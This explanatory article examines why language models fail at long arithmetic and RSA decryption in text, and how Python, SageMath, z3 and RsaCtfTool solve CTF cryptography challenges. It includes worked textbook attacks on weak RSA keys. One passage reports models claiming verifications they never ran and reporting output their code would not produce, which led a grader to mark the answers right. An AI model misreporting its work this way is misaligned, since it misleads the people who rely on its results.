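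Written steps help only if each one is easy enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer network to split problems such as 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 80 × 40 and so on. The network got the individual products right but had to add them all in one step, and it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. Keeping a running total would have turned the last step into a series of two-number additions.

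Training a model to use a particular multiplication method can make it less accurate if it already has its own. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave two Qwen models extra training on about 1,000 worked solutions for each of three methods: working in columns, splitting one number into parts, and rounding then correcting. They tested the models before and after training on 144 problems per method. The smaller model gained 1 correct answer and lost 113, and the larger gained 4 and lost 117. Training on the general format of worked solutions, without any particular method, also reduced accuracy. The researchers found some missing partial products in the wrong answers but no dropped carries.

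Two other remedies change how a model handles digits. One has the model write the answer in reverse, so that it can work through the columns of 592 × 392 from the units upwards and has each carry before it needs it. The other, called Abacus embeddings, labels each digit with its position in the number, which makes it easier to match units with units and tens with tens. Ni concludes that both work well when developers train a model from scratch but often cannot be added to an existing large model. For existing models, Ni found that the most consistent improvements came from training on varied numerical examples and from written working or other support during use.

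### How the work grows with length

Adding two n-digit numbers takes n column additions, but multiplying them takes n × n digit products, which must then be added up. That is 9 products for three-digit numbers, 400 for 20-digit numbers and 380,689 for 617-digit numbers. Working in groups of three digits reduces the last figure to 206 × 206 = 42,436, but each product is then a three-digit multiplication such as 592 × 392.

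Balter and colleagues estimate the effect on accuracy as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of an error at each step and N is the number of steps in the multiplication. This is the same formula that applies to close carries, and it assumes that errors are independent. To multiply two 617-digit numbers correctly half the time, a model could make no more than about one error in 550,000 digit products, even if it added them perfectly.

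Their own tests measured difficulty as the total number of digits in both numbers multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64, and two five-digit numbers score 100. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, fell to 50% accuracy at scores between 51 and 74, or roughly four digits per number. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and only began to fail at around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models, so much of its advantage probably came from longer working.

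*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. It proposes storing each number in one token to avoid such long working. The number of tokens used also depends on how familiar the procedure is. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), multiplication in base 7, which models rarely see, took 7,391 tokens on average. On six-digit base-7 products, the reasoning model R1-14B was right 14% of the time on its first attempt, but it solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct.

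Accuracy has nevertheless improved quickly. In April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported that frontier models kept accuracy above 50% on products of numbers with up to eight digits, but that every model it tested failed at 15 digits. By June, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 whose hardest problem was multiplying two nine-digit numbers.

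The best recent results come from Mohsenvand's October 2026 comparison, which used the same settings and token limit for products as for sums. The table shows how many of 20 products were correct at each length.

| Model | 6 digits | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
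| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 |

The top four models also got every shorter product right. At 20 digits, Mistral-Large-4 and GLM-5.3 failed only when they ran out of tokens. Gemma 4 31B always finished at 15 and 20 digits but gave 26 wrong answers, so a larger token limit alone would not have helped it.

These results leave a large gap between 20 digits and 617. Multiplying two 617-digit numbers with just one token per digit product would take more than 11 times the token limit in this test. Mohsenvand proved that if each step can depend on everything written before it, passing a finite set of tests cannot rule out an error in a longer calculation.

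Mohsenvand's own system avoids this problem by giving the model only one small picture of the working at a time. The model passed the same exhaustive check for long multiplication as for addition, with 1,553 possible pictures instead of 242. But the system is slow. Multiplying a five-digit number by a four-digit number takes 56 steps, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 96. Both counts fit the formula 2m(n + 2) for an n-digit number times an m-digit one, which gives 763,846 steps for two 617-digit numbers. At about a tenth of a second per step on a laptop, that product would take around 21 hours. Python does the same multiplication in a few millionths of a second.

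## Modular exponentiation and factoring worked out in text

Each step of an RSA decryption multiplies two numbers, divides the product by the modulus n and keeps only the remainder. The division adds work, and keeping only the remainder discards the part of the product that language models estimate best.

### What a remainder leaves out

Dividing 44 × 44 by 187 gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 66. A rough estimate of the product is enough for the quotient, but the decryption discards the quotient and continues with the remainder. With a 617-digit modulus, a solver needs roughly the first 618 digits of the product to find even the first digit of the remainder.

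Knowing the last digit doesn't help much either. The next square, 66 × 66 = 4,356, is even, but its remainder mod 187 is 55, which is odd, because the reduction subtracts 187 an odd number of times (23). Qwen3.5-2B often got the parity of the product right in the multiplication tests, but that doesn't determine the parity of the remainder.

The same difficulty appears in addition. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add lists of numbers under a modulus. They note that networks learn ordinary addition easily but struggle with modular addition because the total keeps wrapping around the modulus. A sum of 64 random numbers below 974,269 wraps about 32 times. To make learning easier, they sometimes trained the network with a modulus several times larger,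 so the total wrapped less often. With 100,000 examples, 97.0% of the network's answers fell within a 5% tolerance, compared with 9.5% for an earlier method.

Products wrap around the modulus far more often than sums do. With a modulus of 187, the product of two random numbers below the modulus wraps about 46 times on average. With a 617-digit modulus, the number of wraps has about 617 digits.

### One wrong square

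Computing 44^23 by repeatedly multiplying by 44 takes 22 multiplications, while square-and-multiply, the method that software uses, takes seven. The solver starts with 44 and squares repeatedly to get 44^2, 44^4, 44^8 and 44^16, taking the remainder mod 187 each time. Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, it then multiplies 44^16, 44^4, 44^2 and 44 together. The table shows the correct remainders next to those that follow from a single mistake in the first square.

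| Power | Correct remainder | Remainder after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 44^2 | 66 | 65 |
| 44^4 | 55 | 111 |
| 44^8 | 33 | 166 |
| 44^16 | 154 | 67 |
| 44^23 | 22 | 66 |

In the correct calculation, the last row comes from three multiplications: 154 × 55 leaves a remainder of 55, 55 × 66 leaves 77, and 77 × 44 leaves 22, which is the message.

Wang and colleagues recorded this mistake from GPT-4.1, which finally chose "None of the above". The right-hand column assumes that every later step is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got this square wrong. On another question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 both failed to multiply 14 by the inverse of 44 mod 67. The inverse is 32, since 44 × 32 = 1,408 = 21 × 67 + 1, and the answer is 46. These models date from the first half of 2025, and the multiplication tests of late 2026 suggest that current frontier models would rarely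 make mistakes on numbers this small.

Squaring makes a small error larger. If the solver squares 65 instead of 66, the result is too small by 2 × 66 − 1 = 131, and the remainder after division is 111 instead of 55. The next squaring gives 12,321 instead of 3,025. Each line after the mistake is still correct arithmetic, so rereading those lines would not expose it.

Some checks would expose the error. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so a solver can test 44 × 44 = 10 × 187 + 65 by comparing remainders. The left side leaves 1 and the right side leaves 0, so the line is wrong. This check misses about one random error in nine, and it works only if the model has written down the quotient. The solver can also encrypt the final answer and compare the result with the ciphertext. Since 66^7 mod 187 is 110, not 44, the message cannot be 66. This check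 shows that the calculation contains an error but doesn't locate it.

### Three thousand multiplications

Decrypting with a 2048-bit private exponent takes 2,047 squarings. About half of the exponent's binary digits are 1s, and each of these after the first adds another multiplication, for a total of about 3,070 multiplications including the squarings. If errors are independent and each multiplication is right with probability p, the decryption is right with probability p^3070. The table compares this with the seven multiplications of the small example and the 17 needed to encrypt with 65,537, the most common public exponent.

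| Accuracy of each multiplication | 7 multiplications | 17 multiplications | 3,070 multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 17% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 93% | 84% | less than one in a trillion |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 4.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 74% |

To have an even chance of success, a model must get each multiplication right about 99.977% of the time, or make no more than one error in about 4,400. Confirming this accuracy with 95% confidence would take about 13,000 correct results in a row. The digit-sum check would relax the requirement to about one error in 490 if the model always did the check correctly and redid every line that failed.

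The amount of text is a harder limit. Long multiplication at this length takes 380,689 digit products, and dividing the result by the modulus takes about as many. The 3,070 steps therefore require roughly 2.3 billion digit products, not counting additions. At one token per digit product, the working would fill the 32,768-token limit in Mohsenvand's tests more than 70,000 times. Working in groups of three digits would still require about 260 million products.

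Even if a model could multiply and reduce 617-digit numbers without writing any working, it would still have to write down the 3,070 remainders, which contain about 1.9 million digits. That is around 630,000 tokens at three digits per token, or 630 pages at 3,000 digits per page. Mohsenvand's picture-by-picture system, at its laptop speed, would need more than seven years for the multiplications alone.

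The model also has to follow the procedure. It must convert the exponent to binary, which by hand means halving a 617-digit number about 2,000 times, then read each binary digit and decide whether to multiply. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) tested this skill by asking models to trace simple programs line by line. Small models sometimes misjudged comparisons as easy as 10 == 10 and took the wrong branch. GPT-4o and o3-mini often skipped the last test of a loop's condition. A skipped step can do as much harm as a wrong digit. In the small decryption, leaving out the final multiplication by 44 gives 77 instead of 22.

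### What networks trained on remainders learned

A model might avoid these intermediate steps if it could learn to produce the remainder directly. Several groups have trained small networks to do this, with moduli far smaller than those used in RSA.

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to train a network on modular arithmetic, with the aim of attacking Learning With Errors, the problem behind several post-quantum ciphers. The problem's equations combine known numbers with a secret under a modulus and add a little random noise. In the simplest version, which had no noise, the network learned to predict a × s mod q from a, with the secret s and the prime q fixed. It reached high accuracy for q up to 22 bits, or about 4 million. At 23 bits, it fell short of 95% accuracy even after 90 million examples.

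The network needed between 10q and 50q examples, although only q different inputs exist. After 10q random draws, only about one input in 22,000 has not appeared, so a high score on random test inputs could reflect memorization. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that memorizing q values is enough to solve the task. Their attack could recover some simple secrets from a partly trained network whose predictions were only roughly right, whereas RSA decryption requires exact answers.

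Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, tested the same task on inputs that the network had not seen in training. For primes between 83 and 293, its accuracy on the training examples was 100% at 83 and roughly 40% to 60% at larger primes, but its accuracy on new inputs was mostly 0%. The wrong answers were off by 30% to 33% of the modulus on average. Random guesses would be off by about a third, so the network had not learned even the approximate size of the remainder.

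One explanation in that paper is that networks learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that slightly reduces the error. This works best when a small change in a number produces a small change in the result, but a remainder jumps from n − 1 back to 0. Exponentiation repeats the problem because the usual way to keep the powers manageable is to take remainders along the way.

Later networks did learn rules that carried over to new inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the products a × b mod 113. The model memorized these early, then seemed to stop improving for a long time. Between 9,000 and 14,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the other 70% correctly, and it finished at 100%.

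The network had learned to turn multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 mod 113, so the network can represent each number by its exponent and add the exponents. For example, 9 is 3^2 and 27 is 3^3, so their product is 3^5, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. The network adds the exponents by rotation, like the helix that other researchers found in language models. Nguyen found the same method for ten primes from 59 to 113, and reports preliminary results in which a two-layer network learned a^b mod 41 perfectly.

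This method cannot simply be scaled up. With a modulus of 113, the network only has to store 112 exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. For large primes, discrete logarithms are hard to find, and Diffie–Hellman, a widely used method for agreeing on a secret key, relies on that difficulty for its security.

RSA moduli are composite, so multiplying two different numbers by the same nonzero number can give the same result. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both leave 12 mod 15. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on 30% of the multiplication tables modulo 143, 154 and 165. For 165, their main example, the network appeared to group numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus, then use a separate rotation method within each group. The evidence is correlational because they did not alter the groups to see whether the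 answers changed. For 187, this grouping would separate multiples of 11 from multiples of 17, so a network that could do the same for a real RSA modulus would already have found its prime factors.

Exponentiation under many moduli is closer to what decryption requires. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer network to compute a^b mod c, with a and b up to a million but c only up to 100. Its test accuracy passed 80% after about 3,000 rounds of 300,000 examples. Drawing the training values of a and b evenly from the whole range gave 13% accuracy, while including many more small values gave 80%.

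The network learned related moduli together. Within 25 rounds, its accuracy on the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from about 20% to 100%. This suggests that it had found some structure they share, since a remainder mod 92 also determines the remainder mod 23. Its errors were also consistent. At one stage of training, it answered 19 in all 10,012 cases where the correct answer was 91. If a language model's errors are similarly consistent, asking it several times and taking the most common answer won't remove them.

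The largest modulus a network can handle is also smaller when that modulus was not in its training data. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) used sequences in which each number is (a × x + c) mod m, where x is the previous number. Networks learned to continue new sequences for m up to 2^32, about 4 billion, when the modulus was fixed, but only up to 2^16, or 65,536, when the modulus was unfamiliar.

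| Study | Operation | Largest modulus learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Multiplication by one fixed secret | 7 digits |
| Nguyen | Multiplication of any two numbers | 3 digits |
| Africa and colleagues | Exponentiation, many moduli | 3 digits |
| *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* | Sequences, fixed modulus | 10 digits |
| *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* | Sequences, unfamiliar moduli | 5 digits |

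Every RSA key has its own modulus, so a model asked to break a key is given a 617-digit number that it has almost certainly never seen. Having learned the table for another modulus doesn't help. The model needs a procedure that works for any modulus, so it has to use long multiplication and division.

### Factoring by search and by guesswork

A model working in text has few ways to factor the modulus instead, the simplest being trial division. If each division takes only ten tokens, a limit of 32,768 tokens allows about 3,280 divisions, enough to try every prime up to about 30,000. That guarantees finding a factor of any composite number up to about 900 million (nine digits). Faster methods need fewer steps, but the steps are more complicated and often involve modular arithmetic.

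Direct tests of language models factoring without tools seem to be rare. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) tested models on eight tasks, including prime factorization, and had them write their steps in a fixed format so that a program could check each one. Across the tasks, models skipped parts of the search, repeated earlier attempts and gave conclusions that contradicted their own working. For factorization, the paper gives an example of a model planning a valid step but carrying it out incorrectly.

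Lu and colleagues also show why good results on easy problems can mislead. They consider a search through d levels of two-way choices, with m correct endings, in which the model keeps the branch it needs at each choice with probability q. Its chance of success is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 98% and ten correct endings, the model succeeds almost every time at 21 levels but only 0.3% of the time at 401. With one correct ending, it fails a third of the time even at 21 levels. Ordinary whole numbers are similarly easy to factor, because half are even and many others have small factors. An RSA modulus has no small factors, so success on ordinary numbers is weak evidence that the model can factor one.

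Instead of searching for the factors, a model can guess them directly. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained networks specifically for this in a Google DeepMind study, *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*. The network starts with every binary digit of both factors blank and guesses them all. It then repeatedly blanks out a block of digits in each factor and guesses again. The table shows how often a single attempt ended with exactly the right factors.

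| Length of each factor | Length of the product | After 1,024 rounds | After 16,384 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 15 bits | up to 10 digits | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| up to 20 bits | up to 13 digits | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| up to 34 bits | up to 21 digits | 0% | 0% |

For 15-bit factors, dividing by every odd number would take at most 16,384 divisions and would always work. The network used as many rounds but failed to factor about one product in eight. The test products were not in its training data, but the same primes appeared there many times in other products, which made the task easier.

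Each additional bit in the factors roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given level of performance. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe this as a kind of learned brute force and conclude that it poses no threat to RSA. If the doubling continued from 20-bit factors to the 1,024-bit factors of a real key, the training needed would grow about 10^302-fold. A general language model without this specialized training would presumably do worse if it had to guess the factors outright.

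### Near misses and remembered factors

A nearly correct guess is usually useless. The number 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013. The wrong pair 1,003 × 1,019 gives 1,022,057, which has the same first four digits and the same last digit. But neither 1,003 nor 1,019 divides the original number, and a private exponent computed from them would not decrypt anything. A model that checks this pair by estimating the product could easily accept it, because the product is wrong only in the middle digits, where models tend to make mistakes.

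The one important exception is when a solver knows at least the leading half of a prime factor's bits. A method Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can then calculate the rest, using software for lattice reduction (finding short vectors in a regular grid of points). O'Donoghue and colleagues tried this on 15,523 products of 68 bits, for which the network had to get the first 18 bits of a 34-bit factor right. It succeeded once. Random guesses that only respected the size of the product would have succeeded 0.62 times on average, so one success is no evidence of skill. The network matched the first ten bits in 1.2% of cases, against 1.0% for those guesses. For a 1,024-bit prime, it would need to get about the first 512 bits right.

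Correct factors can also give a false impression of a model's ability. The factors of many RSA challenge numbers have been public for years and may be in a model's training data. If the model gives them after a page of plausible working, the correct answer is not evidence that the working produced it. A fair test needs a product of newly chosen primes.

Models also describe calculations they did not run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a case where the reasoning model QwQ-32B cited a "numerical verification" that it had not performed. In another, a model reported output that its own code would not have produced. The reported figures matched the correct option, so the grader marked the answer right. These cases come from environmental science, but they are also a reason to doubt a model's claim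 that it multiplied two factors and recovered the modulus.

Checking the factors of a 2048-bit modulus by multiplying them takes about 95,000 digit products. Even at one token each, that is nearly three times the 32,768-token limit. A model working only in text would therefore struggle to confirm the right factors even if it were given them.

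## What Python, SageMath, z3 and RsaCtfTool compute

Decrypting one message with a 2048-bit RSA key takes about 2.3 billion single-digit multiplications if done by long multiplication, but one line of Python does it in a fraction of a second. The model still has to choose what to compute, and each of the four tools below handles a different kind of calculation.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool returns |
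|---|---|---|
| Python | A program that works on whole numbers | The exact result |
| SageMath | A program that works on finite fields, curves, polynomials or lattices | Exact field elements, points, roots or short vectors |
| z3 | Unknowns and the conditions they must meet | Values that fit, "unsat" if there are none, or "unknown" |
| RsaCtfTool | An RSA public key, often with a ciphertext | The private key or the message, if an attack works |

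For their CTF tests, Wang and colleagues gave the models Python 3.10, SageMath 10.5 and other tools such as yafu, a factoring program.

### Python's whole numbers

Many programming languages store a whole number in 64 bits, which is enough for about 19 digits. Python uses more storage as a number grows, so only the computer's memory limits its length. It typically splits the number into 30-bit chunks, so a 2048-bit number fills 69 of them. Multiplying two such numbers by long multiplication takes 69 × 69 = 4,761 chunk products, while doing it with their 617 decimal digits would take 617 × 617 = 380,689 single-digit products. The processor calculates each product exactly and the program records every carry, so multiplying longer numbers takes more time but still gives an exact result.

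Python's standard functions cover most RSA arithmetic. For the small key with n = 187, `pow(7, -1, 160)` returns the private exponent 23, and `pow(44, 23, 187)` returns the message 22. The function `math.gcd(44, 187)` returns the factor 11. Typing `44**23 % 187` also gives 22, but Python computes the whole 38-digit power before taking the remainder. With a 2048-bit key, that power would have about 10^619 digits, far too many for any computer to store. The three-argument `pow` avoids this by taking remainders along the way.

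The library function `bytes_to_long`, common in CTF challenges, converts text to a number by treating the character codes as base-256 digits. The codes for U and D are 85 and 68, so "UD" becomes 85 × 256 + 68 = 21,828. Another function turns the decrypted number back into text.

A correct Python program avoids the carry, alignment and remainder errors that models make in text. Its arithmetic is exact for whole numbers, but the `/` operator returns an approximation with about 16 significant digits, so cryptographic programs use `//`, which gives the exact whole-number quotient. Python's standard library has no functions for factoring, elliptic curves or lattice reduction.

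### One message, two exponents

The BlueHens challenge shows how much plain Python can do. Its two ciphertexts are c₁ = m^71 mod n and c₂ = m^101 mod n, with the same message m and the same modulus n. The attack relies on the equation 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, and Euclid's algorithm finds the two multipliers through these divisions:

- 101 = 1 × 71 + 30
- 71 = 2 × 30 + 11
- 30 = 2 × 11 + 8
- 11 = 1 × 8 + 3
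- 8 = 2 × 3 + 2
- 3 = 1 × 2 + 1

Working back up from the last line expresses 1 in terms of larger and larger remainders. It gives 1 = 3 × 3 − 8, then 3 × 11 − 4 × 8, then 11 × 11 − 4 × 30, then 11 × 71 − 26 × 30, and finally 37 × 71 − 26 × 101. The message follows from the rule that multiplying powers adds their exponents:

c₁^37 × c₂^−26 = m^(37 × 71 − 26 × 101) = m^(2,627 − 2,626) = m (mod n).

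The negative exponent means raising the inverse of c₂ to the power 26. In Python, the whole formula is `pow(c1, 37, n) * pow(c2, -26, n) % n`.

With the challenge's 308-digit modulus, the formula requires 14 modular multiplications and one inverse. Doing the multiplications in text would take about 1.3 million single-digit products, not counting the divisions by n. Python computes the formula in a few milliseconds at most. The table shows which steps the model does and which the software does.

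| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Notice that both encryptions use the same n and the same message | Model |
| Choose the common-modulus attack | Model |
| Write the program and load n, c₁ and c₂ | Model |
| Find 37 and −26 | Software, though a model could do it in text |
| Invert c₂, compute the powers and reduce the product mod n | Software |
| Convert the resulting number to text | Software |
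| Decide whether the text looks like a flag | Model |

Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model solved the challenge at its high reasoning setting. It identified the shared modulus and wrote a script that recovered the flag, UDCTF{3uc1id_th4_60at}.

The software would have computed an unsuitable attack just as exactly. *Attacks on RSA*, a university textbook chapter, describes the common-modulus attack and four others, each for a different mistake in setting up RSA. One applies when the public exponent is 3 and the message is short. The flag has 22 characters, or 176 bits, so its cube has at most 528 bits and is smaller than a 1,024-bit modulus. With that exponent, the message would simply be the cube root of the ciphertext. But the flag's 71st power has more than 12,000 bits. It exceeds the modulus, so encryption keeps only the remainder, and an ordinary 71st root of the ciphertext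 would not recover the message.

To recover m directly, the common-modulus attack also requires exponents with no common factor and a c₂ that has an inverse mod n. If the exponents were 15 and 21, which share the factor 3, the smallest positive combination the solver could get is 3 × 15 − 2 × 21 = 3, which yields m^3 mod n instead of m. For a message as short as this flag, taking the cube root would then recover m. If c₂ has no inverse mod n, Python reports an error, but the attacker could then normally factor n, because the gcd of c₂ and n would be one of the secret primes.

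### What SageMath adds

SageMath programs look much like Python programs, but they can also work directly with more abstract mathematical objects, such as finite fields. A finite field is a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The remainders mod 17 form a field because 17 is prime, but the remainders mod 187 do not, because 11 and 17 have no inverses.

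A field's size can also be a power of a prime, in which case its arithmetic differs from taking remainders mod that size. zkSecurity's *Cryptography challenges @KalmarCTF 2026* describes a challenge that uses a field whose size is a 256-bit number. The number is the sixth power of the prime 6,821,063,305,943, though it could be mistaken for a prime modulus. Each element of the field is a polynomial with six coefficients, which are remainders mod that prime. In SageMath, `GF(q)` sets up the correct arithmetic for a field of size q. A plain Python program that took remainders mod q would give wrong answers without raising an error.

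SageMath can also add points on elliptic curves. One very small curve contains the points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 2x + 2 mod 17. Adding two points on such a curve takes a few multiplications and a modular inverse. For example, adding (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3). Once the user has defined the curve and a point P, SageMath adds P to itself with `2*P`.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is the result of adding a public starting point to itself a secret number of times, and that number is the private key. SageMath can recover the private key if the number of points on the curve has only small prime factors, because it can then split the problem into smaller ones. Curves used in practice typically use primes of about 77 digits, and if such a curve is well chosen, SageMath's methods would take far too long.

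### Lattice reduction

Many attacks on public-key ciphers turn the search for a secret into a search for a short vector in a lattice. A lattice is the grid of points produced by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. Lattice reduction replaces the starting vectors with shorter ones that produce the same grid.

Suppose an RSA key has n = 90,581 and e = 17,993, and the owner chose a very small private exponent d to make decryption faster. By the definition of d, the product d × e is 1 more than a multiple of φ. Since φ is close to n, d × e is also fairly close to a multiple of n. The solver can express this with two vectors:

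(300, 17,993) and (0, 90,581).

Subtracting k times the second vector from d times the first gives (300d, 17,993d − 90,581k). This vector is short if d is small and d × e is close to k × n. The factor 300, roughly the square root of n, keeps the two coordinates similar in size.

SageMath's `LLL()` function reduces these vectors and finds (1,500, −616), possibly with the signs reversed. The first coordinate gives d = 1,500 / 300 = 5, and the second fits k = 1, since 5 × 17,993 − 90,581 = −616. Then φ = 5 × 17,993 − 1 = 89,964. Because φ = n − (p + q) + 1, the primes add up to 618. The two numbers with sum 618 and product 90,581 are 239 and 379.

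This is a version of Wiener's attack, which *Attacks on RSA* presents using continued fractions, a close relative of Euclid's algorithm. Lattice reduction in two dimensions is a similar computation, but other attacks use dozens of dimensions. A stronger method by Dan Boneh and Glenn Durfee works when d is below about n^0.292, or 598 bits for a 2048-bit modulus. Normally d is about as long as the modulus, so neither attack applies.

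zkSecurity's solution to the hardest KalmarCTF challenge combines lattice reduction with several other SageMath functions. The challenge used a modulus of about 82 digits, which was easy to factor, and printed sums of two huge powers of a secret message. The solution uses lattice reduction to find a relation with small coefficients between the powers, then eliminates the unknowns one at a time. This leaves one polynomial of degree between 10 million and 20 million, and one of its roots reveals the message. The whole calculation took about 17 hours of processor time on one core.

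In high dimensions, the LLL algorithm finds fairly short vectors but often misses the shortest, and several post-quantum ciphers rely on the difficulty of finding it. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, concludes that using the attack against the current US standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice ciphers for ordinary computers, such as those that run SageMath.

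### How z3 works with bits

z3 searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, so the user doesn't have to list the steps of the calculation as in a Python program. The user declares unknowns, usually with a fixed width such as 32 bits, and writes equations between them. If z3 finds a solution, it returns only one. A careful user checks for others that may exist by excluding the first solution and running the solver again.

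Numbers of fixed width wrap around when they get too large. With 8 bits, the largest number is 255, so 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. Processors do arithmetic this way, as do many ciphers and random number generators. To solve equations in this arithmetic, z3 can treat each bit as an unknown that is either true or false and translate each operation into logical conditions on the bits.

This suits two operations that are common in cryptographic code. A right shift moves every bit one or more places to the right and fills the gap with zeros. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Suppose a program computes x XOR (x shifted right by one) for a secret 4-bit number x, and the result is 1011. If the bits of x are a, b, c and d, the conditions are:

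- a = 1
- a XOR b = 0
- b XOR c = 1
- c XOR d = 1

Each line determines one more bit, so x is 1101, or 13. The shift adds no difficulty, because it only changes which bits appear together. A 32-bit x would give 32 short conditions, which a solver handles almost instantly.

Python and SageMath use a random number generator called the Mersenne Twister, built largely from shifts and XORs. After seeing 19,937 independent bits of its output, an attacker can work out its internal state and predict all later output. In the KalmarCTF challenge with the unusual field, SageMath discarded some of the generator's values, so the attacker didn't know how many values lay between the ones they saw.

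The solution starts from a relation that the challenge's author derived by studying the generator. It links the values at positions 0, 792 and 1,246 in the sequence. Three unrelated values would satisfy it only about once in 537 million attempts, so a match almost certainly reveals their true spacing. Software searches for matches, and an SMT solver such as z3 can then help test possible gaps between groups of matched values until the whole state is known.

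Multiplication is much harder to express this way. Multiplying two 1,024-bit primes involves more than a million products of bit pairs, and the carries link bits across the whole number. Calculating the product is still easy, because each step follows from the one before. To factor the modulus, z3 would have to work back from it to the primes, trying values for bits and backtracking whenever it reached a contradiction.

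The contradictions come too late to help much. For example, 8,051 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, so the last three bits of its two factors must multiply to a number that also leaves 3. The factors' remainders can be 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 5 and 7, or 7 and 5. Every odd remainder for one factor has exactly one match for the other, so the condition doesn't rule out any odd remainder. The same holds for any number of final bits, and the number of possible pairs doubles with each additional bit.

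Declaring the unknowns as ordinary whole numbers instead of fixed-width ones does not solve the problem, because no general method solves equations that multiply unknown whole numbers. z3 may return "unknown" or run indefinitely. Dedicated factoring programs can factor far larger numbers than z3 can.

### RsaCtfTool and keys with known weaknesses

RsaCtfTool tests an RSA key for many known weaknesses. Its documentation, which the software directory ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists nine attacks that don't require factoring the modulus and about 45 ways of trying to factor it. The user supplies a public key file or the values of n and e, and can add a ciphertext or several more keys. The table shows some of the weaknesses.

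| Weakness | Test |
|---|---|
| One prime is below 100,000 | Divide by small primes |
| The two primes are close together | Fermat's method |
| Two keys share a prime | Take the gcd of their moduli |
| The ciphertext shares a factor with n | Take the gcd of the two |
| The private exponent is too small | Wiener's or Boneh and Durfee's attack |
| One prime minus 1 has only small factors | Pollard's p − 1 method |
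| Someone has already published the factors | Look up n in the online database FactorDB |

Two RSA keys that share a prime are easy to break, even if they are very long. Given the moduli 187 and 209, a solver can compute their gcd, 11, and divide each modulus by it to get the other primes, 17 and 19. The same calculation takes a fraction of a second for 617-digit moduli, although factoring either one alone might be impractical.

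Fermat's method factors n by writing it as a difference of two squares, since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The search starts with the smallest whole number a whose square is at least n, and checks whether a² − n is a square. For n = 8,051, the square root is about 89.7, so a starts at 90. Then 90² − 8,051 = 8,100 − 8,051 = 49 = 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. The first try also works for 187, which is 14² − 3².

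If a² − n isn't a square, the solver increases a by 1 and tries again. The key from the lattice example, 90,581, takes nine tries, from 301 to 309. The last gives 309² − 90,581 = 4,900 = 70², and so the factors 239 and 379. The number of tries is roughly

(q − p)² / (8√n),

as long as the primes p and q are not too far apart. For 90,581, this gives about 8.

By this formula, the method factors a 617-digit modulus at once if its two 1,024-bit primes agree in about their first 155 digits. Two primes chosen independently at random usually differ within the first digit or two, and the search would then take more than 10^300 tries.

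RsaCtfTool can run a single attack, such as `fermat` or `common_modulus`, or try them all, with an optional time limit. The model therefore doesn't always have to recognize the weakness itself. According to the documentation, which also recommends the specialized programs msieve, yafu and cado-nfs for harder factoring problems, the tool can't break every key in a reasonable time and only supports moduli with exactly two prime factors. If RsaCtfTool finds nothing, the key may still have a weakness that it doesn't test for or didn't have time to find.

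### The cost of factoring a sound key

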